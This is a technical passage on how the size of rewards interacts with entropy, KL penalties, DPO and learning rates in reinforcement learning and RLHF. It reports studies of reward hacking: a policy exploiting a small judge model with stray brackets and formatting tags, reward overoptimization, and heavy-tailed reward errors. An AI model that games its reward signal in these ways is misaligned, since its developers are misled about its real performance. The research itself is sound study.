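so a reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to the other. If they choose response 1 in three comparisons out of four, the gap is ln 3, or 1.10. If they choose it 95% of the time, the gap is 2.94. Adding a constant to both rewards changes nothing, but doubling the gap from 1.10 to 2.20 changes the predicted preference from 75% to 90%, which the comparisons would contradict. Disagreement among the choices therefore fixes the scale. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally: with a known level of noise, the frequencies of people's choices reveal the size of the rewards, whereas noiseless choices between behaviours do not.

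On this scale, if people prefer response 1 to response 2 three times out of four, the best policy at β = 1 makes response 1 three times as likely, relative to response 2, as it is under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the factor is 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

The reward scale measures how consistently people prefer a response, not how much better it is. If everyone prefers the version without a typo, the reward gap is very large, even though the typo may hardly matter. If people split 60 to 40 between two answers to a serious question, the gap is only 0.41.

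#### What shifts the scale

The Bradley–Terry scale describes a reward model that fits the true preference frequencies exactly. Real ones depart from it for at least three reasons.

Label noise shrinks the gaps between scores. Suppose annotators truly prefer response 1 in 95% of comparisons, but a random tenth of the labels get flipped. The observed frequency falls to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and the gap falls from 2.94 to 1.82. A true preference of 60% falls to 58%, which shrinks its gap by only a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32. Because this noise shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones, multiplying the scores by a constant can't undo it.

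Regularisation, which penalises a network for large weights or outputs, has a similar effect. Adding a penalty of 0.05 times the squared gap to the loss on the 95% pair gives a fitted gap of 1.43, about half the true one.

The length of training matters most when the labels are one-sided. If every label favours response 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, however large the gap gets. Gradient descent from a gap of zero with a step size of 0.01 reaches a gap of about 2.2 after 1,000 steps, 4.6 after 10,000 and 6.9 after 100,000. At β = 1, the best policy would then favour response 1 by an extra factor of about 9, 97 and 990 respectively. A real reward model learns from many pairs, which limits this growth, but any pairs that it can separate perfectly still push up the scale of its rewards.

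Gao and colleagues had to correct for such a shift. In their experiments, a large reward model stood in for human judges and always chose the response it scored higher, so the labels did not show how close the two scores were. The smaller reward models trained on these labels had a miscalibrated scale, so the researchers then rescaled the models' scores to fit labels that included the large model's confidence.

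A reward model's accuracy doesn't indicate its scale either, because accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher. Zheng and colleagues found that their reward models were about as accurate after 200 training steps as after 1,000, yet the 200-step version gave unsatisfactory results in reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that it produced smaller gaps between the scores of the two responses. They didn't test this, and the shorter training may also have left other flaws that accuracy doesn't measure.

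### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. It turns the formula for the best policy around, so that the policy itself defines a reward:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant

The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two of them. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected one y₂, the predicted preference is the Bradley–Terry probability for the gap

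β [ ln(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − ln(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)) ]

and training adjusts the policy to predict people's choices. The comparisons fix the gap, and β determines how much the policy must change to produce it. If people prefer y₁ three times out of four, the gap must be 1.10. At β = 1 the policy makes y₁ three times as likely relative to y₂, and at β = 0.5 nine times.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that β acts as an inverse temperature here. A larger β makes the policy's predictions of people's choices sharper for the same change in its probabilities, so the policy needs to change less and stays closer to the reference.

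They argue that a single β for all pairs is too rigid, and their method, ε-DPO, chooses one for each pair. It relies on a consequence of the formula for the best policy. Dividing β by a factor λ is the same as multiplying the rewards by λ, and the best policy then becomes proportional to

π*(y)^λ · π₀(y)^(1−λ)

In the earlier example, the best policy for a reward of 1 gives odds of 0.302 for a correct answer, and the reference policy gives odds of 1/9. With λ = 5, the odds become 0.302⁵ × 9⁴ = 16.5, or a probability of 0.943, as in the table. Someone who has both models can therefore estimate the effect of a different reward scale without training again. The relation is exact for whole responses but approximate when applied to one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as language models require.

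At each training step, ε-DPO uses this to estimate two nearby policies, one for a slightly smaller β and one for a slightly larger β. If either β would separate the preferred response from the rejected one more clearly than the current β, the method uses it for that pair. The average of the chosen values becomes the starting β for the next step.

On Llama-3-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, ε-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 40.3% for ordinary DPO. The length control corrects for the benchmark's preference for long answers. On Arena-Hard, ε-DPO scored 36.7% and DPO scored 32.6%. The two methods did not differ on MT-Bench. Lee and colleagues took the results for the other methods from earlier papers, so differences in training set-up may account for part of the gaps.

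How β should vary between pairs remains unsettled. β-DPO, an earlier method, raises β for pairs with large implied reward gaps, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn from them. Lee and colleagues found that ε-DPO tends to raise β for pairs with small gaps instead, where the policy is uncertain. Giving each pair its own β also does more than rescale the rewards, because it multiplies different gaps by different factors.

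### What the penalty does in practice

The formula for π* describes the end point of training, but most runs stop earlier. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty's effect by comparing a proxy score, from the reward model used in training, with a gold score, from the large reward model that stood in for people. As training continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, which they call overoptimization.

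Gao and colleagues then trained with different values of β. A larger penalty gave a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score at that divergence was the same. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping training early. This suggests that the ratio of reward to β determines where a run stops on the curve of gold score against KL divergence, but doesn't affect the curve's shape. The run stops before the curve's peak if rewards are too small for β, and goes past the peak if they are too large. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend strongly on other training settings.

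Their other experiments had no KL penalty to balance against the reward. They expected rescaling the scores to have no real effect on reinforcement learning without one, because the Adam optimizer largely cancels the size of the gradients. Rescaling has no effect at all on best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is ln n − (n−1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, at every reward scale.

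Zheng and colleagues considered a KL penalty with β = 0.05 critical for stable training, and it let them train for longer. They contrast this with earlier work at Anthropic, which used 0.001 and found no significant effect. The coefficients differ by a factor of 50, but they can be compared directly only if the rewards have the same scale.

In Zheng and colleagues' recommended set-up, the program subtracts a running mean from the scores, divides by a running standard deviation, clips the result and then subtracts the KL penalty. If the reward model's scores become ten times larger, the division removes the factor of ten, so β = 0.05 always means a penalty of 0.05 standard deviations of the scores per nat of KL. If the program normalised the total after subtracting the penalty, it would shrink both parts equally, and the scores would still be ten times larger relative to the penalty.

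The formula for the best policy doesn't fully explain their results. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy at β = 0.05 would have a KL divergence of 1/(2 × 0.05²) = 200 nats from the reference. Clipping the scores to between −0.3 and 0.3, one of the settings they tried, limits that divergence to at most 0.6/0.05 = 12 nats. But the policy they trained improved its answers while its divergence stayed close to zero. The penalty may therefore have helped by making training more stable rather than by changing the policy that training converges to.

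Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compare training with and without a penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, which contains school-level maths problems, with β = 0.05. Answers were checked either by a simple rule or by a small language model, which the policy could learn to exploit, for example with stray brackets and formatting tags. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

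| | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

The penalty prevented a collapse when the larger model could exploit the judge. With the reliable rule, it lowered the smaller model's score by 8 percentage points. The penalty's effect on the best policy can't explain that drop. A correct answer earned 2, so at β = 0.05 the best policy's odds of answering correctly are e⁴⁰ times the reference policy's. It would answer nearly every problem correctly unless the reference policy had practically no chance of doing so. The penalty must therefore have hindered learning on the way to the best policy. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for these tasks, so a smaller value might have done less harm.

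### Resetting the reference policy

One way to loosen the penalty during training is to replace the reference policy with the current policy from time to time. If training reaches the best policy before each reset, the effect on the final policy is easy to calculate. After the first stage, the policy is proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). This becomes the new reference, so the second stage multiplies it by exp(r/β) again. After k stages the policy is proportional to

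π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

which is the best policy for the original reference with β/k, or with rewards k times as large. In the earlier example with a reward of 1 and β = 1, successive stages raise the probability of a correct answer from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94%. No stage moves the policy more than 0.12 nats from its latest reference, but the total divergence from the original is 1.96 nats, exactly as with a reward of 5 and no resets. (The same algebra makes the step size of an idealised policy update act as a KL penalty against the previous policy.)

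A smaller β should therefore be able to do anything that resets can. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on a task of summarising Reddit posts, again using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained with a version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Their version doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. They reset the reference model every 200 steps. The table shows how often the large reward model scored the trained model's summary above a reference summary.

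| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets performed clearly better for three of the four models. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues also tried a range of fixed values of β, and none matched the resets. A third version kept the original reference but lowered the coefficient to β/i in the i-th stage, so each stage had the same best policy as the corresponding stage with resets. It did better than a fixed β but worse than resets.

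The proxy scores roughly matched the algebra's predictions. After 1,200 steps, they were similar for a run with resets and β = 0.3 and a run without resets and β = 0.06, but the gold score was much higher with resets. The algebra predicts only the reward model's score, and two policies with the same score can differ in quality.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets lead training to flatter regions, where small changes to the network's weights hardly change the score. Within each stage, the gradient first jumped and then shrank, mostly after the score had stopped rising. As it shrank, the reward model's errors on the policy's current responses also fell, which they take to mean that each new stage starts where the reward model is more accurate. They argue that a falling β can't have the same effect, because the penalty still pulls the policy towards the original reference instead of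 holding it near the good region it has found.

The advantage didn't carry over to a second task, the general instructions in AlpacaFarm. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons when trained with resets, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% when trained with an ordinary KL penalty. Resets may therefore help only with some reward models or training lengths.

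The best method on AlpacaFarm was a direct penalty on the squared size of the policy gradient, with no KL penalty at all. It won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. Its coefficient, λ, responds to the reward scale in the opposite direction from β. Writing J for the expected reward and ∇J for its gradient, multiplying the rewards by c gives

cJ − λ‖c∇J‖² = c (J − cλ‖∇J‖²)

so larger rewards strengthen this penalty, whereas they weaken a KL penalty. Someone who multiplies the rewards by 10 would have to divide λ by 10 to keep the same balance. In practice, Ackermann and colleagues clip large gradients, which weakens the dependence.

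### Adjusting β to reach a chosen divergence

Developers can set a target KL divergence instead of fixing β themselves. The program then raises β when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this as a common practice and cites early RLHF work by Ziegler and colleagues.

This is the KL counterpart of automatic temperature tuning, and it makes the final policy independent of the reward scale for the same reason. By the variance rule, a target of K nats requires

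β ≈ (standard deviation of r) / √(2K)

For K = 10 and a standard deviation of 1, β is about 0.22. If the scores are five times larger, β settles at about 1.1, and the final policy is the same.

As with a shared temperature, the size of rewards still matters between prompts, and the policy changes most on those where the reward model's scores differ most between responses. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 for half of the prompts and 3 for the other half, an average target of 10 nats gives β = 0.5. The variance rule then puts the first group 2 nats from the reference and the second 18 nats.

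A fixed KL target also discards the information in the Bradley–Terry scale. If people's choices are close to coin flips, a well-calibrated reward model assigns similar rewards to the responses, and a fixed β keeps the policy near the reference. An adaptive β shrinks until the policy has moved 10 nats, as far as it would if people's choices were nearly unanimous. The weaker the evidence about people's preferences, the more likely the extra movement is to follow the reward model's errors.

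### Reward errors that no coefficient repairs

These calculations all assume that the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is finite. Kwa and colleagues study the case where it is infinite. They write the reward as the response's true value, which they call its utility, plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

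They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction is simple. Pick a large threshold t, and raise the probability of rewards above t to a/t, for some constant a. Since these rewards all exceed t, they contribute at least a to the average. The cost in divergence is about

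(a/t) ln( (a/t) / P(r > t) )

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises.

If a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x of at least 1, it has a one in a billion chance of exceeding 1,000. Raising that chance to 1 in 100 adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of 112.5 nats.

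For a heavy-tailed reward, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every β, so no best policy exists and the objective can grow without limit. Making β larger or the rewards smaller doesn't help, because a heavy-tailed reward multiplied by any positive constant is still heavy-tailed.

Exponential tails are a borderline case, in which the scale of the rewards determines whether the KL penalty keeps the objective bounded. If the chance of a reward above x is exp(−x/s), the average of exp(r/β) is finite only when the KL coefficient β is larger than s. Doubling the rewards doubles s, so a β that was large enough to bound the objective may become too small.

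Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the true utility isn't heavy-tailed, a policy whose divergence is close to zero has about the same average utility as the reference policy. The policy's very large average reward then comes almost entirely from the error. This holds even if the error depends on the utility.

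Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering β towards zero raises the best policy's utility without limit if neither the error nor the utility is heavy-tailed, the two are independent, and utility has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think that real reward models violate it. They suggest that this is the likely explanation for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues saw. Responses with large errors may tend to be bad ones, in which case favoring them lowers utility even without heavy tails.

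The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but a training run may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow, which might let utility grow too. A language model with a limited context length has only finitely many possible responses, so its rewards can't be strictly heavy-tailed, though they can look heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

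Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward model scores are heavy-tailed, using two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens with both, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, while its KL divergence from the Llama model would be 13.35 nats, because the Llama model was so unlikely to write that input. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails, and other reward models may behave differently.

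An adaptive β doesn't remove the danger. Kwa and colleagues argue that with heavy-tailed errors in the reward and a fixed target for the KL divergence, a policy would probably gain more reward by making rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses, so its utility would end up close to the reference policy's.

Bounding the reward rules out the catastrophe, since the divergence and the reward are then both limited. One way to bound it is to clip normalised scores, as Zheng and colleagues do. But a bound can distort the task if very large rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If the designer clips its rewards, the agent has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

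## Reward size against the learning rate

The temperature α and the KL coefficient β help determine which policy is best, while the learning rate η determines how far each update moves towards it. Whether rescaling the rewards also requires adjusting η depends on what the algorithm updates.

### Value estimates and policy parameters

Q-learning with a table needs no conversion, because η is only the fraction of an error that the agent corrects.

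Many other algorithms adjust the policy directly. The simplest version keeps one number θ(a), called a logit, for each action and turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(a′))

The logits have no unit, because they stand inside exponentials. Policy gradient methods move them in the direction that raises the expected reward J. For a task with one state and one step, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the update as

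θ(a) ← θ(a) + η π(a) (r(a) − J)

The bracket is the advantage, which is in reward units. The change in θ has no unit, so η must be in inverse reward units. Multiplying all rewards by c gives

θ(a) ← θ(a) + (η c) π(a) (r(a) − J)

and c appears only in the product ηc. Under plain gradient ascent, rewards that are ten times as large therefore have exactly the same effect as a learning rate that is ten times as large.

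Suppose two actions have equal logits and give rewards of 1 and 0. Then the expected reward J is 0.5, and its gradient is 0.25 for the better action's logit and −0.25 for the other's. With a learning rate η of 1, the gap between the logits becomes 0.5 after one step, and the better action has probability 0.62. If the rewards are 10 and 0, the gap becomes 5 and the probability 0.993. Lowering η to 0.1 brings the probability back to 0.62.

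The large step looks harmless here because the gradient is exact, but real agents estimate the gradient from sampled actions. The simplest estimate multiplies the reward by the gradient of ln π(a) for the action taken. If the rewards are 2 and 1, as in the earlier one-step task, and the agent's first action is the worse one, a step with η = 1 lowers the probability of the better action from 0.5 to 0.27. Later samples can easily correct this mistake. If the rewards are 20 and 10, the probability falls to about 1 in 22,000, so the agent may never try the better action again. Subtracting an accurate estimate of J from the reward would make this step raise the better action's probability instead, but early in training the agent has no accurate estimate.

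### How large a step the theory allows

Mei and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient reaches the best policy if the step size is small enough. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a task with one state, they show that the gradient of J changes by at most 5/2 times the distance the logits move. A step of 2/5, the inverse of that number, can then never lower J. With this step size, the shortfall from the best possible reward after t steps is at most

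5 / (p² t)

where p is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point during training.

For rewards between 0 and c, J and its gradient are c times as large, so the gradient can change c times as fast. The theorem's step size becomes

η = 2 / (5c)

and the bound on the shortfall becomes 5c/(p² t), which is the same fraction of the reward range as before. Adding a constant to all rewards leaves r(a) − J unchanged, so only the width of the range matters.

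In tasks with many states, the theorem's step size is (1−γ)³/8 for rewards between 0 and 1, so it is (1−γ)³/(8c) for rewards between 0 and c. At γ = 0.99 this is about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ for c = 1 and a tenth of that for c = 10. These steps are far smaller than those used in practice because the theorem must hold for the worst possible task. The bounds are loose even for easy tasks. In the two-action example with η = 2/5, the theorem guarantees a shortfall of at most 20/t, while the actual shortfall is about 1.25/t after many steps.

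In an example from Mei and colleagues, three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts with probabilities 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, training with a learning rate of 2/5 gets close to the best policy within 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves to the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 steps to leave it. With rewards a tenth as large and the same learning rate, it would need about ten times as many steps.

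Very large rewards don't help either. If the rewards are multiplied by 1,000 and η stays at 2/5, a single step from the bad starting point raises the probability of the second-best action to 0.999998 and lowers the probability of the best action to about 1 in 550,000. The gradient is then so small that escaping takes roughly 7,000 steps, as it did at the original scale, even though η c is 1,000 times as large.

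With an entropy bonus in a one-state task, the theorem by Mei and colleagues requires η to be at most 1/α. Both sides are in inverse reward units, so the condition still holds if rewards, α and η are all converted to a different unit. The size of the rewards isn't part of the condition, but it still affects how fast training converges. In the two-action task with α = 1 and η = 1, rewards of 1 and 0 make the remaining error in the logits shrink by 39% per step near the end of training. With rewards of 10 and 0, the error shrinks by only 0.009% per step, because the worse action has become so rare that the gradient almost vanishes.

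### The step size as an inverse KL coefficient

The factor π(a) in the gradient causes these long delays, since it slows learning about unlikely actions. Policy mirror descent removes it by measuring the size of a step differently. Mirror descent is a general optimisation method in which each update follows the current gradient while paying a penalty for distance from the current point. If the distance is the ordinary squared one, the result is gradient descent. For a policy, the usual distance is the KL divergence from the previous policy π_k, so the update maximises

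Σ π(a) Q(a) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_k)

This is the KL-penalised objective from the previous section, with π_k as the reference and 1/η in place of β. Its solution is therefore

π_{k+1}(a) ∝ π_k(a) exp(η Q(a))

*Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026), which applies the method to policies that generate actions in one pass through a network, gives the same formula with λ in place of 1/η, where λ is in reward units per nat. In the two-action task with equal starting probabilities and η = 1, one step raises the probability of the better action to 0.731. With rewards ten times as large, one step raises it to 0.99995, and lowering η to 0.1 brings it back to 0.731.

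With one state and fixed rewards, the steps accumulate in the same way as the reference resets in the previous section:

π_k(a) ∝ π_0(a) exp(k η r(a))

This is the best policy under a KL penalty towards the starting policy with β = 1/(ηk). Doubling the rewards halves the number of steps needed to reach it. Stopping early can therefore have the same effect as a KL penalty, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding.

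The match is exact only in this simple case. When actions affect later states, the Q-values change as the policy improves, and the exponent contains η times the sum of the Q-values of all the policies so far. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy is included in the values of later states, like the entropy bonus. *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats such a penalty as part of the task's objective, alongside entropy. The penalty for moving away from the previous policy is only part of the algorithm.

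A penalty towards a fixed reference changes which policy is best, so the ratio of reward to β still matters after unlimited training. A penalty towards the previous policy vanishes when the policy stops changing. With exact values, it affects how fast the policy reaches the optimum, and the ratio of reward to λ matters less the longer training lasts.

Reward size can also affect how reproducible training is. *Mirror Descent Beyond Euclidean Stability* (Vansover-Hager, Schliserman et al., 2026) constructs a smooth three-dimensional problem in which mirror descent amplifies a tiny change in the starting point. The amplification grows exponentially with ηT, where η is the learning rate and T is the number of steps, until the difference is no longer tiny. Multiplying the objective by c has the same effect as multiplying η by c, so in this problem the amplification also grows exponentially with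 the scale of the objective. Adding a penalty that pulls towards a fixed point stabilises the process, but a penalty that pulls towards the starting point helps only partly. The problem is a worst case built for the proof, and the effect may be much weaker in real policies.

### Two penalties in 500,000 training runs

Algorithms can combine an entropy bonus with a penalty for leaving the previous policy. The update then maximises

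Σ π(a) Q(a) + α H(π) − λ KL(π‖π_k)

and setting the derivative to zero gives

π_{k+1}(a) ∝ π_k(a)^(λ/(α+λ)) · exp(Q(a)/(α+λ))

Each update keeps a fraction λ/(α+λ) of the old logits and adds Q/(α+λ). With α = 1, λ = 9 and rewards of 1 and 0, the gap between the logits is 0.1 after one step and 0.65 after ten, and it approaches 1. For fixed rewards, the limit depends only on α, and λ affects only the speed. If the rewards are 10 and 0, all these gaps are ten times as large, unless α and λ also grow tenfold.

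Kleuker, Plaat and Moerland (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent*, tested such algorithms in more than 500,000 training runs on four small tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm, catching a falling object, and an exploration test called DeepSea. Neural networks represented the policy and the Q-values. For each version of the algorithm, they tried hundreds of combinations of α and λ, with five training runs per combination on each task.

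The combinations of α and λ that worked formed an L shape when plotted. When either coefficient was small, performance depended mainly on the other. Some penalty was necessary, but either kind could partly replace the other, probably because the update divides the Q-values by α + λ, so the larger coefficient determines how strongly the policy responds to them. The two penalties aren't equivalent in the long run, but the difference may not appear in runs of limited length.

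Few combinations of settings worked well. Kleuker and colleagues measured the share that reached a given normalised return, averaged over thresholds from 0.9 to 1. The share was 7.5% for entropy with the KL divergence, 14% when a distance based on the largest action probability replaced the KL divergence, and 0.01% for the worst pair of penalties.

They then multiplied the rewards in CartPole so that the highest possible return ranged from 5 to 1,000, and repeated the search with 841 pairs of α and λ for each version. The smallest α and the smallest λ that allowed successful learning both grew roughly linearly with the maximum return. They measured each minimum where the other parameter was too small to affect it.

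This is close to what the units predict. If α, λ and the rewards all grow by c, every policy update stays the same, so the smallest workable coefficients should be proportional to the rewards. The review draft of *On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent* (2025) contains the fitted lines:

| Coefficient | Fitted minimum for a maximum return of x | At x = 1,000 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
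| α | 0.0002x − 0.0171 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| λ | 0.0045x + 0.1433 | 4.6 | 0.88 |

Exact proportionality would give lines through zero. The line for α is negative for maximum returns below about 85, but a real minimum can't be negative, so a straight line doesn't describe the smallest rewards well. Exact proportionality isn't expected anyway, because the networks' starting weights didn't change with the rewards and the program limited the size of the gradients to 1 at every reward scale.

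Kleuker and colleagues also tried lowering λ linearly to zero during training. With entropy and the KL divergence, the best 1% of settings averaged between 0.94 and 0.99 when λ was constant, depending on how the program handled α, and between 0.48 and 0.97 when λ fell to zero. Lowering λ has much the same effect on the size of updates as raising the rewards, so the policy changes in larger and larger steps at the end of training. Tomar and colleagues had earlier found that lowering λ helped, but they didn't use an entropy bonus.

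### Updates that compensate for reward size

Several common techniques cancel some or all of the effect of reward size on the length of a step. One is a trust region with a fixed radius, as in trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which looks for the best new policy whose KL divergence from the old one is at most δ. Since δ is in nats, multiplying the rewards doesn't change which policies are allowed or which of them is best. In the two-action task with δ = 0.01, the largest allowed step always raises the probability of the better action from 0.5 to 0.57. The λ that gives the same step is about 3.5 for rewards of 1 and 0, and 350 for rewards of 100 and 0.

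A fixed radius has the same drawback as a fixed entropy target. The policy moves just as far when the estimated advantages are tiny and mostly noise as when they are large and reliable.

Adam, the optimizer that SAC uses for its temperature, also cancels the scale. With m as the running average of a parameter's gradient and v as that of its square, Adam changes the parameter by

η m / (√v + ε)

Multiplying all gradients by c multiplies both m and √v in Adam by c, so the step hardly changes. The learning rate is therefore in the units of the parameter. In a steady run, the only exception comes from the small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, which shrinks the steps if rewards are so small that the gradients are close to ε.

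The table shows the probability of the better action after one step from equal probabilities. The rewards are c and 0, and η is 0.25 for Adam and 1 for the other methods that use a learning rate.

| Update rule | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.993 | almost 1 |
| Gradient clipped to length 1 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mirror descent | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.99995 | almost 1 |
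| Adam | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| KL radius of 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Adam compensates for the scale of the rewards only if that scale stays constant. With its usual settings, its running average of the gradient (m) mostly reflects the last 10 or so updates, and its running average of the squared gradient (v) the last 1,000. If the rewards suddenly become ten times as large, m adjusts long before v does. If the gradient is otherwise steady, the steps grow to about five times their normal length within 20 updates and are still 25% too long after 1,000.

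Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold. The threshold is in the same units as the gradient, so a threshold of 1 may affect no updates at one reward scale and all of them at another. In the table, clipping makes the step independent of c only once the rewards are large.

Gradient clipping can also make training with Adam depend on reward size again. Suppose most batches of experience have a gradient of length 0.1, and a rare batch containing a big win has one of length 2. With a clipping threshold of 1, the rare batch counts ten times as much as an ordinary one. If all rewards are multiplied by 10, the lengths become 1 and 20, and clipping reduces the second to 1, so the rare batch counts no more than the others. Adam can't undo this because it averages only the clipped gradients. Dividing advantages by their spread acts as an adaptive step size, but has side effects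 of its own.

### Ratios inside one loss

No treatment of the total gradient can correct the balance between its parts. Take the two-action policy after its first step, with a gap of 0.5 between the logits, and add an entropy bonus with α = 1. For rewards of 1 and 0, the gradient for the better action's logit is

0.235 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.12

so training makes the better action more likely. For rewards of 0.1 and 0, it is

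0.235 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.09

and training makes it less likely. Adam takes a full-sized step in both cases, but in opposite directions. It cancels the effect of c on the length of the step and leaves the soft-optimal policy, which depends on the ratio of reward to α, where it was.

The same problem arises when one network produces both the policy and the value estimates, as in many versions of PPO. Training then usually minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

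policy loss + w · value loss − α · entropy

The policy loss is in reward units, and the value loss, a squared error, is in squared reward units. If the rewards and value estimates both grow by a factor of c, the policy loss grows by c and the value loss by c², while the entropy stays the same. To keep the balance, the value loss weight w must be divided by c and the entropy coefficient α multiplied by c. Multiplying the rewards by 10 without changing anything else gives the value loss ten times as much weight relative to the policy loss, and the entropy bonus a tenth as much. Clipping the gradient of the summed loss then shrinks the policy gradient because the value gradient is large. With separate networks and optimizers, w doesn't affect the policy's updates in this way, but α must still be multiplied by c.

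### Raising the rewards during training

If larger rewards were always equivalent to a larger learning rate, slowly raising either one should have the same effect. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Reward Inflation*. They use the term for a deliberate increase in rewards, not for the entropy effect that Yu and colleagues gave the same name. The experiment raised the rewards by 2% every 100,000 steps, to 1.8 times their original scale after 3 million steps and 7.2 times after 10 million, and measured performance in the original rewards.

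The first experiment tested DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table, on 30 Atari games with eight runs each. Inflation raised the mean score from 219.5 to 244.8, on a scale where random play scores 0 and human play scores 100. The program replaced each reward with its sign before inflating it, so all games started with rewards of the same size.

The second experiment trained SAC on eight simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. The table gives scores averaged over the tasks. On each task, 0 is the worst result of any method and 100 is the best.

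| Change during training | Normalised score |
|---|---|
| Rewards fall 2% per 100,000 steps | 36.8 |
| No change | 68.6 |
| Rewards rise 1% | 79.8 |
| Rewards rise 2% | 81.3 |
| Rewards rise 5% | 71.5 |
| Rewards rise 10% | 46.6 |
| Learning rates rise 2% | 59.2 |

These scores exaggerate the differences because they are relative to the range between the methods. At 2%, the return rose from 4,399 to 5,102 on the Walker2d robot and from 15,241 to 15,607 on HalfCheetah, but fell from 4,763 to 4,346 on Ant. On most tasks the change was smaller than the spread between runs. But raising the learning rates gave a lower average return than raising the rewards on six of the eight tasks, a higher one on Ant and the same on Reacher, so the two changes weren't equivalent.

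The mechanisms above explain much of this. Larger rewards don't act as a larger learning rate when SAC's critic updates its value estimates. All the networks also used Adam, which almost entirely cancels such slow growth. A 2% rise spread over 100,000 updates lengthens the steps by only a few hundredths of a percent, whereas raising the learning rate lengthens them directly, by 80% over the run. SAC also adjusted its temperature automatically, so the weight on entropy could change with the rewards.

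#### Old rewards in the replay buffer

A constant scale would have little effect on such an agent, so the benefit probably comes from the change in scale. DQN and SAC learn from a replay buffer, a store of the last million steps. Lee, Kim and colleagues inflated each reward before storing it and did not rescale it later, so the buffer contained rewards on different scales. A new reward counted for 1.02¹⁰ = 1.22 times as much as the same reward earned a million steps earlier.

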